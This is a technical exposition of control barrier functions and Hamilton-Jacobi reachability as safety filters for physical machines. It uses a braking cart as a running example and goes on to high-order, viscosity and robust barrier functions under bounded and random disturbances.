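Ames and colleagues prove that if a system stays in a closed and bounded set, then $h$ satisfies the inequality for some $\alpha$, so requiring the inequality rules out no safe set of this kind. For an unbounded set this can fail. In their counterexample, $\dot h = 1 + x_1 h$, where $x_1$ is one of the state variables. The set is safe because $\dot h = 1$ on its boundary. But at any positive value of $h$, a sufficiently negative $x_1$ makes $\dot h$ arbitrarily negative, so no function of $h$ alone can bound $\dot h$ from below.

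The inequality can also bring the machine back after noise or a model error has pushed it out of the set. If $\alpha$ is negative for negative $h$, the inequality requires $h$ to rise outside the set. This works only if some command can make $h$ rise. The cart has no such command while it is moving forward, because even full braking only holds $h$ constant.

### The smallest sufficient change

Many machines are *control-affine*: their motion has the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where the command enters only through multiplication and addition. The chain rule then gives

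$$\dot h = \nabla h \cdot f + (\nabla h \cdot g)\,u.$$

Once the filter has measured the state, everything here except $u$ is a known number. The filter picks the allowed command closest to the desired one:

$$\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\,\|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot f + (\nabla h \cdot g)\,u \ge -\alpha(h), \quad u \in U,$$

where $U$ contains the commands that the actuators can deliver. The inequality makes a flat cut through the space of commands, and the cost is a round bowl. If $U$ also has flat sides, this is a *quadratic program*, with a single lowest point that standard software finds quickly. If the command entered the motion nonlinearly, the acceptable commands could form a curved region or several separate ones, and the search would be much harder. Ames and Xu's group report that related quadratic programs ran between 200 and 1,000 times a second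 on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars.

With one inequality and no actuator limits, there is even a formula. Let $s = -\alpha(h) - \nabla h \cdot f - (\nabla h \cdot g)\,u_{\text{des}}$ be the amount by which the desired command falls short. Then

$$u = u_{\text{des}} + \max(0, s)\,\frac{(\nabla h \cdot g)^{\top}}{\|\nabla h \cdot g\|^2}.$$

A filter that makes the smallest change to the command at each moment can still keep a robot from completing its task. Suppose a robot that sets its own velocity heads straight for a goal directly behind a round pillar. At the pillar, the filter removes the part of the command that points into it, which is the whole command, so the robot stops there permanently. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and trajectories that run off to infinity, for controllers that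 would reach their goal from anywhere without the filter.

### The cart's filter

For the cart moving forward, $\dot h = -v - (v/2)u$. With a rate of 1 per second, the inequality becomes

$$u \le 2\left(\frac{h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At a gap of 6 metres and a speed of 4 m/s, $h$ is 2, so the filter requires $u \le -1$ m/s². Suppose the controller outputs full acceleration, $u = 2$. The margin would then shrink at 8 m/s instead of the permitted 2, a shortfall of 6. The formula gives a correction of $-3$, which brings the input to the same limit of $-1$ m/s². The least-restrictive filter would not intervene, since the cart is still 2 metres from its stopping curve.

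If the controller keeps commanding full acceleration, after one second the cart is 2.6 metres from the wall, moving at 2.7 m/s, with 74 centimetres of margin. The required braking rises to about 1.56 m/s² and then falls as the cart slowly approaches the wall. The control does not chatter, and the brakes never reach their limit.

The rate sets how early the filter acts:

| Rate $\gamma$ (per second) | Gap below which the filter demands braking, at 4 m/s | Highest command allowed at 6 m and 4 m/s |
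|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 m | −1.5 m/s² |
| 1 | 8 m | −1 m/s² |
| 2 | 6 m | 0 |
| 10 | 4.4 m | no restriction |

Every rate gives the same guarantee on paper. A very high one behaves almost like the least-restrictive filter, including its intolerance of delay.

Full braking always satisfies the inequality for this $h$, but so does full acceleration into the wall when the cart stands still against it, because $v = 0$ makes $\dot h$ zero for every command. The invariance theorem does not apply to a control law that accelerates here, because it assumes a law without jumps and this one must brake fully at nearby boundary states. A cart that starts with positive $h$ never reaches this state, and the comparison argument covers only such starts. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control* (2020) criticizes the literature for widely extending the result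 to the boundary anyway.

### When the command does not appear

The obvious certificate for the cart is the gap, $h = p$. Its rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't contain $u$, so the inequality is $v \le p$ and no command can affect it. When the gap is 4.1 metres and the speed is 4 m/s, the inequality holds and the filter allows full acceleration. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 3.69 metres and the speed is 4.2 m/s. The inequality now fails for every command, and a crash is certain. Hobbs and colleagues note that even unlimited actuators would not help enforce such a constraint.

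*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines the *relative degree* of $h$ as the number of times one must differentiate $h$ before the control appears. The relative degree is two for $h = p$ and one for $h = p - v^2/4$. Constraints on position usually have relative degree two, because motors produce forces, which change speeds.

A *high-order CBF* applies the inequality in stages. For relative degree two, define

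$$\psi_1 = \dot h + \alpha_1(h), \qquad \psi_2 = \dot\psi_1 + \alpha_2(\psi_1).$$

The command appears in $\psi_2$, and the filter keeps $\psi_2 \ge 0$. If $\psi_1$ and $h$ are both positive at the start, then $\psi_1$ stays positive by the comparison argument, and $h$ in turn stays positive by the same argument. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) allows any class-K function at each stage, whereas an earlier method used only fixed rates.

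Ames, Coogan and colleagues use a version with fixed rates for a simulated two-legged robot on stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres means a fall. The foot must be on the stone at the end of the step. They turn this requirement into two constraints that apply throughout the step, keeping the moving foot inside one circle and outside another so that it can only land on the stone. Both constraints have relative degree two.

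For the cart with $h = p$ and both rates equal to 1, $\psi_1 = p - v$, and the filter requires $u \le p - 2v$. The condition $v \le p$ is a headway rule that requires the cart to be at least one second from the wall at its present speed. At 6 metres and 4 m/s, the filter requires exactly full braking. At 4.5 metres and the same speed, it requires braking at 3.5 m/s², which is beyond the brakes' limit, even though the cart could still stop in time. At higher speeds, the headway rule is too lenient. A cart 8 metres away at 7 m/s satisfies it but needs 12.25 metres to stop.

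Choosing $\alpha_1(p) = 2\sqrt{p}$ for the first stage fixes both errors. The condition $\psi_1 \ge 0$ becomes $v \le 2\sqrt{p}$, which is the stopping curve again, and full braking always satisfies the second stage. *Verification of High-Order Control Barrier Functions by Computing Class K Functions* (2025) derives an upper bound of the same square-root form for machines with limited inputs and looks for polynomials below it. High-order CBFs therefore solve the problem of the missing command, but their design still has to account for how hard the machine can brake.

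### Programs without a solution

If no command satisfies all the constraints, the quadratic program has no solution, and the engineer has to decide in advance what the machine does in that case. The most common cause is limited actuators. Ames and Xu's group had this problem with adaptive cruise control, where a car has to keep its distance from the one ahead. Their first $h$ was the gap minus 1.8 seconds times the car's own speed. In simulation the car kept that headway, but it exceeded typical comfort limits on acceleration because the design had assumed unlimited wheel force. They then derived new functions from the distance needed to brake within the limits.

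*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies a point on a line with acceleration between $-2$ and $2$ and five constraints on its position and speed. One constraint is that its speed towards position $-1$ may not exceed its distance from there. At position 2 and a speed of 2.8 towards $-1$, the point satisfies this constraint with a margin of 0.2, but the CBF inequality requires an acceleration of 2.6, which exceeds the maximum. A high enough rate in the inequality would bring the required acceleration within the limit. At position 1.8 and the same speed, the margin is zero, so the point needs an acceleration of 2.8 whatever the rate.

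They fix this by admitting fewer states. They halve the first-stage rates of two position constraints, which excludes both of these states, and prove that a solution then exists everywhere in the smaller set for any common final rate of at least 7/19. The same change works for the cart. With a first rate of 0.5, it must stay at least two seconds from the wall at its current speed, and its brakes always suffice at speeds up to 4 m/s. But at 4 m/s it needs a gap of 8 metres, twice its stopping distance.

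Constraints can also conflict. Suppose the cart must not drop below 3 m/s, so that $h_2 = v - 3$ and, at rate 1, $u \ge -(v-3)$. At 6 metres and 4 m/s, the wall requires $u \le -1$ and the minimum speed requires $u \ge -1$, so only $u = -1$ satisfies both. At 5.5 metres and the same speed, the wall requires $u \le -1.25$, and no command satisfies both. Each function is a valid CBF on its own, but no tuning can make them compatible, because a cart that must keep moving towards the wall will eventually hit it.

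When safety conflicts with performance, the standard solution is to give safety priority. Ames and Xu's group add a penalised slack variable to the performance goal, such as reaching the desired speed, and keep the safety constraint hard. Two safety constraints can't be ranked so easily, so the designer has to check in advance that they are compatible. For linear systems with linear constraints, Mousavi and colleagues give an exact check that applies when the constraints and the actuator limits act on the command along a few independent directions. Each constraint is then an upper or lower bound on one number, and a solution exists if no lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the same number. With suitable weights in the objective function, the filter only has to clip those numbers to their bounds. In a nonlinear aircraft simulation, a filter that constrained only roll rate and sideslip let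 the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above the limit of 0.008 g. A clipping filter that also constrained the load kept it to 0.00771 g with the same two controls.

### Finding a valid function

Finding a valid $h$ is the harder problem. Wabersich and colleagues call principled methods for finding CBFs, especially with limited inputs, an open research question. For their simulated pendulum, they chose an elliptical safe set by hand. The filter worked without chattering, but the ellipse covers only about a fifth of the angles and speeds that the constraints allow, and notably less than the Hamilton-Jacobi safe set. Li (2021), in *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis*, notes that the set of a CBF typically lies strictly inside the largest safe set. A value function can serve as the CBF for small systems, while researchers train neural networks to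 approximate one for large systems.

*Sum-of-squares programming* searches for $h$ among polynomials. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative, and software can find such sums efficiently. Let $\rho$ be positive at the allowed states, and let $\beta$ be a proposed safe control law. Ames, Coogan and colleagues ask for a number $\epsilon > 0$ and sums of squares $s_1$ and $s_2$ such that

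$$-h - \epsilon + s_1\rho \qquad \text{and} \qquad \dot h_\beta + \gamma h - s_2 h$$

are both sums of squares, where $\dot h_\beta$ is the rate of change of $h$ under $\beta$. The first expression forces $h$ to be negative wherever $\rho$ is. The second gives the CBF inequality wherever $h \ge 0$. The cart passes with $\rho = p$, $\beta = -2$ and $h = p - v^2/4 - \epsilon$: for $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = \gamma$, the first expression is $(v/2)^2$ and the second is zero.

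The method has three limits. The motion must be polynomial or approximated by polynomials. The unknowns multiply each other, as in $s_2 h$, so the software has to alternate between fixing one and solving for the other, with no guarantee of finding the best $h$. The problem also grows quickly. For ten state variables, a polynomial of degree eight already leads to a matrix with 1,001 rows.

A *backup manoeuvre* gives $h$ more directly. The designer picks a control law $\beta$ that should keep the machine safe, such as braking or swerving, and defines $h(x)$ as the smallest margin on the trajectory from $x$ under $\beta$. By this definition, $h$ cannot fall while the machine follows $\beta$, so $\beta$ always satisfies the inequality. Since $\beta$ also respects the actuator limits, the program always has a solution. The quality of the safe set depends on the manoeuvre. For the cart, full braking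 gives $p - v^2/4$, while gentle braking at 1 m/s² gives $p - v^2/2$, which is also valid but requires 8 metres at 4 m/s. Wabersich and colleagues describe a filter of this family that kept a racing drone inside a virtual fence at 100 km/h using only onboard computing.

*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) computes such an $h$ during operation by simulating the manoeuvre from the present state. Because the simulation is finite, the result is a true CBF only if the worst moment always comes before the simulation ends. Many backup methods avoid this condition by requiring the manoeuvre to end in a set already known to be safe, but this requires finding such a set first.

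The filter also needs the slope of $h$, and Knoedler and colleagues show that a simulation in time steps can give a badly wrong value, because the worst moment usually falls between two steps. At 3.4 m/s the cart takes 1.7 seconds to stop, and the slope of $h$ in $v$ is $-1.7$. With steps of half a second, the computed slope is $-1.5$. The filter then calculates that the margin shrinks at 0.4 m/s even under full braking, and at a rate of 1 it finds no solution once the margin is below 40 centimetres. At 3.6 m/s the error goes the other way, and the filter accepts braking that is too gentle. Knoedler and colleagues remove most of the error by fitting a smooth curve through the simulated points. In their tests on a real quadcopter, a version that treated model errors as bounded disturbances did better than one that ignored them.

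### Discrete time

A computer issues commands in steps. Holding the cart's command of $-1$ for a tenth of a second leaves a margin of 1.8025 metres, 7 millimetres less than the continuous inequality promised. The discrete-time condition avoids the discrepancy by constraining the next state directly:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge \alpha\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number, the fraction of the margin that must remain after each step. After $k$ steps, $h$ is at least $\alpha^k$ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative at any step. With $\alpha = 0$, the machine may use up its whole margin in one step. For the cart at 6 metres and 4 m/s, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and ten steps a second, the margin after the next step must be at least 1.8 metres, which requires $u \le -0.99$.

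In discrete time, testing only at the boundary is not enough, because a step can jump over it. Wabersich and colleagues point out that Nagumo's theorem has no general discrete-time counterpart. The filter's optimisation problem is also usually no longer a quadratic program. The cart's next speed depends on $u$, and $h$ contains the square of the speed, so the condition contains $u^2$. This causes no difficulty with one input, but with many inputs the optimisation problem may be much harder to solve.

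The choice $h = p$ is still poor, though less obviously so. The command now affects the next gap, but full braking changes it by only 1 centimetre. At a gap of 4.1 metres and a speed of 4 m/s, the condition with $\alpha = 0.9$ still allows full acceleration. One step later it requires braking at 10.2 m/s², five times the cart's maximum.

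## How the two certificates are related

For the cart, the value function $V = p - v^2/4$, which solves the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality, is also a control barrier function that never requires more than full braking. For most machines, the match is less exact because of the size of the safe set and the smoothness of the function.

### One function or many

The model, the margin function $\ell$ and the horizon determine a single value function, whose safe set is the largest possible, but many functions can satisfy the CBF inequality. For the approaching cart, both $p - v^2/4$ and $p - 5v^2$ satisfy it, although the second requires a distance of 80 metres at 4 m/s.

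A valid CBF can never certify more states than reachability does. The set it certifies is control invariant and contains no failure states, so it lies inside the largest such set, which is the one reachability computes (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*). Conversely, the infinite-horizon value function satisfies the CBF inequality for every decay rate wherever it has a gradient, because the best command keeps it from decreasing. If it is differentiable everywhere, it is a CBF with the largest possible set.

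How much of the largest safe set a hand-built CBF leaves out depends on its design. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) compared safe sets from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a backup manoeuvre and sum-of-squares programming. They concluded that for many practical problems a good backup manoeuvre gives a set close to the largest one.

### A value function with a barrier's rate

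A filter that never let $V$ fall would never let the cart approach the wall, while the least-restrictive filter waits until the boundary and then switches. Choi and colleagues instead build the permitted rate of approach into the score. Their *control barrier-value function* is

$$B_\gamma(x,t) = \inf_{\delta}\ \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} e^{\gamma(\tau - t)}\,\ell(x(\tau)).$$

Only the exponential factor is new, and it gives later margins more weight. At $\gamma = 1$ per second, a margin of 2.2 metres one second from now counts as much as 6 metres now. If a cart's gap shrinks no faster than this, the shrinking does not lower its score.

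The factor is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of a margin. $B_\gamma$ therefore has exactly the same safe set as $V$ for every $\gamma$. What changes is the equation:

$$\min\Big\{\ell - B_\gamma,\ \ \frac{\partial B_\gamma}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d \nabla B_\gamma \cdot f + \gamma B_\gamma\Big\} = 0.$$

The second entry must be at least zero, so some command always keeps $B_\gamma$ from falling faster than $\gamma B_\gamma$, even under the worst disturbance, which is the CBF inequality. If the dynamics are affine in the control and the disturbance, and the control limits are linear, a quadratic program can enforce this inequality. The program has a solution wherever $B_\gamma$ has a gradient.

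Choi and colleagues tested this on a point with bounded acceleration and a bounded disturbance to its velocity. The filtered controller did not reach its target within five seconds with $\gamma = 0$ or $\gamma = 0.2$, but it did with $\gamma = 0.5$. They also tested a Dubins car, a standard model of a car that moves at constant speed and is controlled only by steering. The new filter steered it around an obstacle more smoothly than the least-restrictive filter did. A CBF filter that used the infinite-horizon value function also kept the car safe, but the car never reached its goal. With the time-limited certificate the car did reach it, because the filter only had to keep the car safe until the deadline.

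The smoothness is not automatic, though, and the cart shows why. With no push, $\gamma = 1$ and a horizon of at least two seconds, the two functions at 4 m/s are:

| Gap | $V$ | $B_1$ | Commands that the $B_1$ filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 2 | 6 | all |
| 4.5 m | 0.5 | 3.23 | full braking only |
| 4 m | 0 | 0 | full braking only |

Wherever $B_\gamma$ is below the present margin, the second entry of the equation is zero, so only the best command passes. The cart's filter does nothing until the gap is about 4.83 metres and then brakes fully. The gentler filter in the previous section uses one rate for the computation and another for the filter. In *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Tonkens and Herbert (2022) show that a solution still exists if the filter's rate is larger than the computation's. They compute with $\gamma = 0$, which gives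 $V$, and choose the filter's rate afterwards.

### Trouble at an infinite horizon

The growing factor causes difficulties if the guarantee has to last forever. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, warn that the infinite-horizon version may be unbounded or discontinuous, and that its equation may have several solutions. All three problems occur even in a system that never moves, with $\dot x = 0$ and $\ell = x$. For $x \ge 0$, the worst weighted margin is the present one, so $B_\gamma = x$. For $x < 0$, the factor multiplies the same negative margin by ever larger numbers, so $B_\gamma = -\infty$. The constant function zero also solves the time-free equation for $x \ge 0$.

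An ordinary discount, which gives later margins less weight, removes these problems but makes the value zero at every safe state over an infinite horizon. The function still marks the safe set correctly, but it is flat there, so a filter can't use it to determine which commands bring the machine closer to danger.

The 2023 paper avoids this problem by looking backwards in time. It starts from a set $C$ and collects the states that the system can only have reached by passing through $C$, under the control that best avoids this and the worst-case disturbance. The resulting value function satisfies the barrier rate, is bounded and continuous, and is the only solution of its equation. Any valid CBF with a fixed rate is the value function that this construction gives for its own safe set. However, the method is designed to find the smallest safe set around $C$, whereas ordinary reachability finds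 the largest one. The set of collected states also needs a smooth boundary. For a point with bounded acceleration and a circular $C$, this set has two sharp corners, and trajectories escape through them.

### Certificates with kinks

The usual definition of a CBF requires a gradient everywhere, and value functions often lack one somewhere. Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, asked which functions deliver what engineers want from a CBF, whether or not they have kinks. They call this the *Barrier Guarantee*. For a fixed rate $\gamma$ and no disturbance, it says that from every state with $h > 0$, and for every factor $\theta$ below 1, some control signal achieves

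$$h(x(t)) \ge \theta\, e^{-\gamma t}\, h(x(0)) \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

The machine stays in the safe set and doesn't approach the set's boundary too fast. The factor $\theta$ covers systems whose controls can get arbitrarily close to the ideal rate without reaching it.

A *viscosity CBF* is a continuous function $h$ that satisfies the CBF inequality in the weak sense used for the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. At a kink, the inequality must hold with the slope of every smooth function that touches $h$ from above at that point. A sharp peak has many such slopes. At a sharp valley, like that of the car heading straight for an obstacle, no smooth function can touch $h$ from above, so the inequality imposes no condition there.

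Hirsch and colleagues prove that three descriptions pick out the same non-negative functions:

- $h$ is a viscosity CBF.
- $h$ provides the Barrier Guarantee.
- If $h$ serves as the margin function, the control barrier-value function equals $h$ for every horizon.

The last description connects the two methods. A solver that starts from an ordinary margin function changes it as the horizon grows, because failure turns out to be unavoidable from some states that are currently safe. If the solver starts from a viscosity CBF, the function stays the same. The first two descriptions also agree for functions that take negative values, and an ordinary CBF is a viscosity CBF with a continuous gradient.

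Their example is a one-dimensional system,

$$\dot x = x + \frac{x + x^3}{1 + |x|}\,u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1,$$

that must keep $x$ strictly between $-1$ and $1$. The natural certificate is the distance to the nearest failure, $h = 1 - |x|$. For positive $x$ the best command is $u = -1$, which leaves an outward drift of $x^2(1-x)/(1+x)$. The state creeps outward whatever the controller does, but $h$ falls more slowly than a rate of 1 permits, so $x$ never reaches the edge. By the usual definition $h$ is nevertheless not a CBF, because it has a peak at $x = 0$. That is the safest state of all, and the system stands still there under every command. As a viscosity CBF, $h$ passes.

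Kinks also occur on the boundary of the safe set. If there is a second wall behind the cart, 9 metres from the first, the largest safe set has a corner at a gap of 9 metres and a speed of 6 m/s, where the cart is just leaving the rear wall and can just stop at the front one. A safe set defined by a differentiable $h$ cannot have such a corner if the gradient of $h$ is nonzero along the boundary. Hirsch and colleagues use the same kind of argument to claim that no CBF can certify an open square, but the claim depends on the gradient condition. Without that condition, a smooth function that flattens out to zero at the edges can certify the square.

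The pointwise maximum of two viscosity CBFs with the same rate is also a viscosity CBF. For example, a certificate for passing an obstacle on the left can be combined this way with one for passing on the right. The pointwise minimum need not be a viscosity CBF, as the earlier example of the cart with a wall ahead and a minimum speed showed.

The guarantee covers only states with $h$ strictly above zero. In the paper's counterexample, a point inside the unit disc can move only up or down, always at speed 1, and outside the disc it is also pulled back towards the disc. The function $h = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ is a valid, smooth CBF. But at the rightmost point of the disc, where $h = 0$, moving either up or down leaves the disc. Switching quickly between the two keeps the point very close to the disc but does not stop it from leaving. If the control can take every value between $-1$ and $1$, the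 point can stand still and stay in the disc.

Hirsch and colleagues expect that if a control barrier-value function converges as the horizon grows, its limit will be a viscosity CBF for the largest safe set. They have not yet proven this, and they leave the precise conditions to future work.

### Repairing a rough CBF

Reachability can also start from a guessed CBF. Tonkens and Herbert put the candidate $h$ on a grid and start the Hamilton-Jacobi computation from it instead of from $\ell$. After convergence, the result is a valid certificate except at points where it isn't differentiable. The set it certifies may be smaller than the largest safe set, but in all of their simulations the two were equal or very close.

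The main advantage is that the computation may be useful before it finishes. If the candidate's set is safe, every intermediate set is also safe, because from any state in an intermediate set the machine can reach the candidate's set without failing on the way. A computation that starts from $\ell$ lacks this guarantee. In a cruise-control simulation, the half-finished certificate was safe when the computation started from a candidate and unsafe when it started from $\ell$. The candidate ignored friction, which helps the car brake, and refinement let the car hold its desired speed of 24 m/s for longer.

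An update can make some invalid candidates less safe, although Tonkens and Herbert state that each update can only make them safer. Suppose the cart's certificate is correct except for a small patch around 2 metres and 4 m/s that it wrongly marks as safe. A cart at 2.4 metres and 4 m/s reaches the patch in a tenth of a second without a crash, so an update over that time marks this state as safe too, although the candidate correctly marked it as unsafe. The error disappears by the time the computation converges, but a filter should not rely on the intermediate results.

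The grid limits the method to about six state variables. For a drone with six variables, Tonkens and Herbert dropped horizontal position and speed and refined a hand-made candidate using the remaining four. The candidate had led to crashes in some tasks and blocked safe goals in others, but the refined version did neither. They say the method often converges faster when it starts from a candidate, but they give no computing times.

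In *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) avoid the grid by searching among polynomials. They start with a small backup set and look for a controller that steers the system into it from anywhere in a larger region, within a fixed time and without exceeding the actuator limits. Under additional conditions, the larger region can then serve as the backup set. Like other sum-of-squares searches, theirs may miss the best region.

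### The methods side by side

Li ran both methods on the same Dubins car, which had to pass a round obstacle of radius 2 on the way to a goal 9 units ahead. Both runs reached the goal without a collision. They are weak evidence about which method is better, because they used one starting state and no disturbance, and Li did not measure the safe sets. Li estimates computing times of seconds to hours for reachability and milliseconds for a CBF, but the first figure is for constructing a certificate and the second is for using one. Looking up a finished value function is also fast, and finding a valid CBF can take an expert far longer than using it.

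| | Value function | CBF | Control barrier-value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | up to the horizon, against bounded disturbances | for all time; the basic form has no disturbance | up to the horizon, against bounded disturbances |
| Safe set | the largest | often smaller | the largest |
| Intervention | usually a switch at the boundary | gradual, at a chosen rate | at a chosen rate, but can be abrupt |
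| Work beforehand | a grid, for up to about six state variables | finding a valid function, with no general method | the same grid |
| Work during operation | a lookup | a small quadratic program | a lookup and a small quadratic program |

Engineers have little reason to guess a CBF by hand for a machine with few state variables. They can compute $V$ on a grid and use it as the CBF in a safety filter with a positive rate, taking care where $V$ is not differentiable. For larger machines the grid computation is infeasible, so they have to accept a smaller safe set or a certificate that needs checking by other means.

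### What both take for granted

The conditions for the Hamilton-Jacobi guarantee also apply to CBFs. Li lists an accurate model, a full description of the obstacles and knowledge of the complete state. A robot that sees only part of a room through a noisy sensor does not meet the last two conditions.

Combining the methods does not relax any of these assumptions, because every version relies on the same model. If the brakes give 1.6 m/s² instead of the modelled 2 m/s², a cart 4.5 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4 m/s will hit it, even though $V$ is 0.5 and $B_1$ is 3.23. If a random push can be of any size, no positive value of either function rules out a crash.

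## From bounded to random disturbances

Every guarantee so far has depended on a bound on the disturbance. But engineers usually model gusts and rough ground as random, often with a normal distribution, which is unbounded. A small bounded disturbance does limited damage that can be calculated. The same is not true in general of a small random disturbance, although a journal published a false theorem to the contrary in 2021.

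### Covering every push in a known set

A *robust CBF* requires the CBF inequality to hold under the worst disturbance. Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, consider motion of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u + E(x)d$, where the disturbance $d$ can take any value in a bounded set $D$. At every safe state, a single allowed command $u$ must satisfy the inequality for every $d$ in $D$. This condition applies the worst-case game of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability at each instant instead of over a whole trajectory.

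Taken literally, the filter would have to check infinitely many inequalities, one for each $d$. Only the worst one matters, so the filter can use

$$\nabla h \cdot f + (\nabla h \cdot g)\,u + \min_{d \in D}\,(\nabla h \cdot E)\,d \;\ge\; -\alpha(h).$$

The minimum does not involve $u$. The filter computes it first, and a quadratic program remains a quadratic program.

For the cart with pushes of up to 0.5 m/s², $h = p - v^2/3$ is a robust CBF. At a rate of 1 per second, the inequality becomes $u \le 1.5\,h/v - 2$. At 6 metres and 4 m/s, the filter requires braking at 1.75 m/s², compared with 1 m/s² for the still-air filter. The still-air certificate $p - v^2/4$ is not a robust CBF, because on its boundary the inequality would require braking at 2.5 m/s², which is more than the cart can deliver.

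Freire and colleagues say a main drawback of robust CBFs is the lack of methods for constructing them. They construct theirs from a controller that already stabilises the machine around a chosen resting point, and measure how much clearance the machine keeps on its way there.

### Letting the set grow

Another approach is to allow the disturbance to push the state out of the safe set and calculate how far it can go. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studied CBFs under errors in the equations of motion. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) defined *input-to-state safety*, under which the system stays in a slightly larger set, $h \ge -\rho$, where $\rho$ depends on the largest disturbance and shrinks to zero with it.

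A controller that is safe without disturbances can fail under a bounded disturbance. For example, suppose $\dot x = -x + x^2 u$ and the state must stay at or below 2. Setting $u = 0$ is safe because $x$ then decays toward 0. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to $u$, a state starting at $x = 2$ initially grows at a rate of 2 and diverges to infinity.

Their remedy is to add a term to the command that pushes away from the boundary. Write $r = \nabla h \cdot g$ for the effect of the command on $h$, and add $r^\top/\epsilon$ to a command that satisfies the CBF inequality at rate $\gamma$. If the disturbance enters through the control and never exceeds $\bar d$, then

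$$\dot h \;\ge\; -\gamma h + \frac{\|r\|^2}{\epsilon} + r\,d \;\ge\; -\gamma h - \frac{\epsilon\,\bar d^{\,2}}{4}.$$

The last step completes the square. When $r$ is large enough for the disturbance to do harm, the added term more than offsets it. So if $h$ starts above $-\epsilon \bar d^{\,2}/4\gamma$, it never falls below that level. In the example, with $\epsilon = 1$ and a disturbance of at most 1, the state stays below 2.25.

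A smaller $\epsilon$ keeps the state closer to the original set but worsens performance. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this on the cart's equations, without limits on the brakes. It uses the headway rule $h = p - v$, a disturbance that swings between $-3$ and $3$ m/s², and a controller that would park the cart 1 metre from the wall. With $\epsilon = 1$, $h$ can fall to $-2.25$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, it can fall only to $-0.225$, but the controller then always brakes 10 m/s² harder, and without the disturbance the cart would stop 11 metres from the wall. Alan and colleagues therefore let $\epsilon$ increase with $h$, so that the extra braking is strong only near the boundary.

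A machine also has the least braking to spare near the boundary. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (Li, Chen and Dimarogonas, 2026) simulates the same system with a limit of 15 m/s² and finds that some choices of $\epsilon$ require more. It derives the exact smallest $\epsilon$ that the actuators can support at each state. For the cart with $h = p - v^2/4$ and a rate of 1, this minimum is $v^2/(4h)$. At 4 m/s, it is 2 when the margin $h$ is 2 metres and 400 when the margin is 1 centimetre. On the boundary no finite value works, because keeping $h$ from falling takes full braking.

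The enlargement is easy to calculate for the cart. If it starts on its still-air boundary at 4 m/s and brakes fully against a steady push of 0.5 m/s², it overshoots by 1.33 metres. Freire and colleagues note that input-to-state safety is usually less conservative than covering the worst case, but that even small violations may be unacceptable. When the obstacle is a wall, the designer has to move the boundary out by 1.33 metres in advance, which gives the same 5.33 metres as the robust certificate.

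The designer does not always need to know the bound. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) adds a term to the inequality that grows without limit as $h$ approaches zero. Close enough to the boundary, this term outweighs any bounded disturbance. But the disturbance must still have a bound, and the actuators must be strong enough to match it.

### Cutting the noise off

The quickest way to apply these methods to random noise is to pick a bound that the noise rarely exceeds. Suppose the cart receives a new random push every tenth of a second, independent of earlier ones and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1/6 m/s². The earlier bound of 0.5 m/s² then equals three standard deviations.

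A normal variable lies more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, the chance that at least one push exceeds the bound is

$$1 - 0.9973^{1000} \approx 93\%.$$

Counting only pushes towards the wall, it is still 74%. The premise of the robust guarantee therefore fails on most trips of this length.

The cart won't necessarily crash on most trips. An isolated breach usually does no harm, although the proof doesn't cover it. Suppose the cart is braking fully on its boundary at 4 m/s when a push of 0.6 m/s² arrives. Over one step, the excess reduces the margin by 2.7 centimetres, while a step in still air increases it by about 13 centimetres.

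A wider cut makes breaches rarer but requires a larger gap:

| Cut, in standard deviations | Largest push covered | Chance of a breach in 1,000 steps | Gap needed at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 m/s² | 93% | 5.33 m |
| 4 | 0.67 m/s² | 6% | 6.00 m |
| 5 | 0.83 m/s² | 0.06% | 6.86 m |
| 6 | 1.00 m/s² | 0.0002% | 8.00 m |

At twelve standard deviations the bound equals the strength of the brakes, and no gap is large enough for a moving cart.

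The third column can serve as a guarantee. If the filter works for every push within the bound, a crash requires at least one breach, so the chance of a crash is no larger than the chance of a breach. This guarantee is useless at three standard deviations, but at five it may be good enough for a short trip. It depends heavily on the tails of the distribution, where data are scarcest. Under a normal distribution, a push beyond five standard deviations occurs about once in 1.7 million steps, or once in two days of continuous operation, so an engineer with a few hours of measurements cannot check that rate. The chance of a breach also grows with time, and at five standard deviations it reaches 44% over a million steps.

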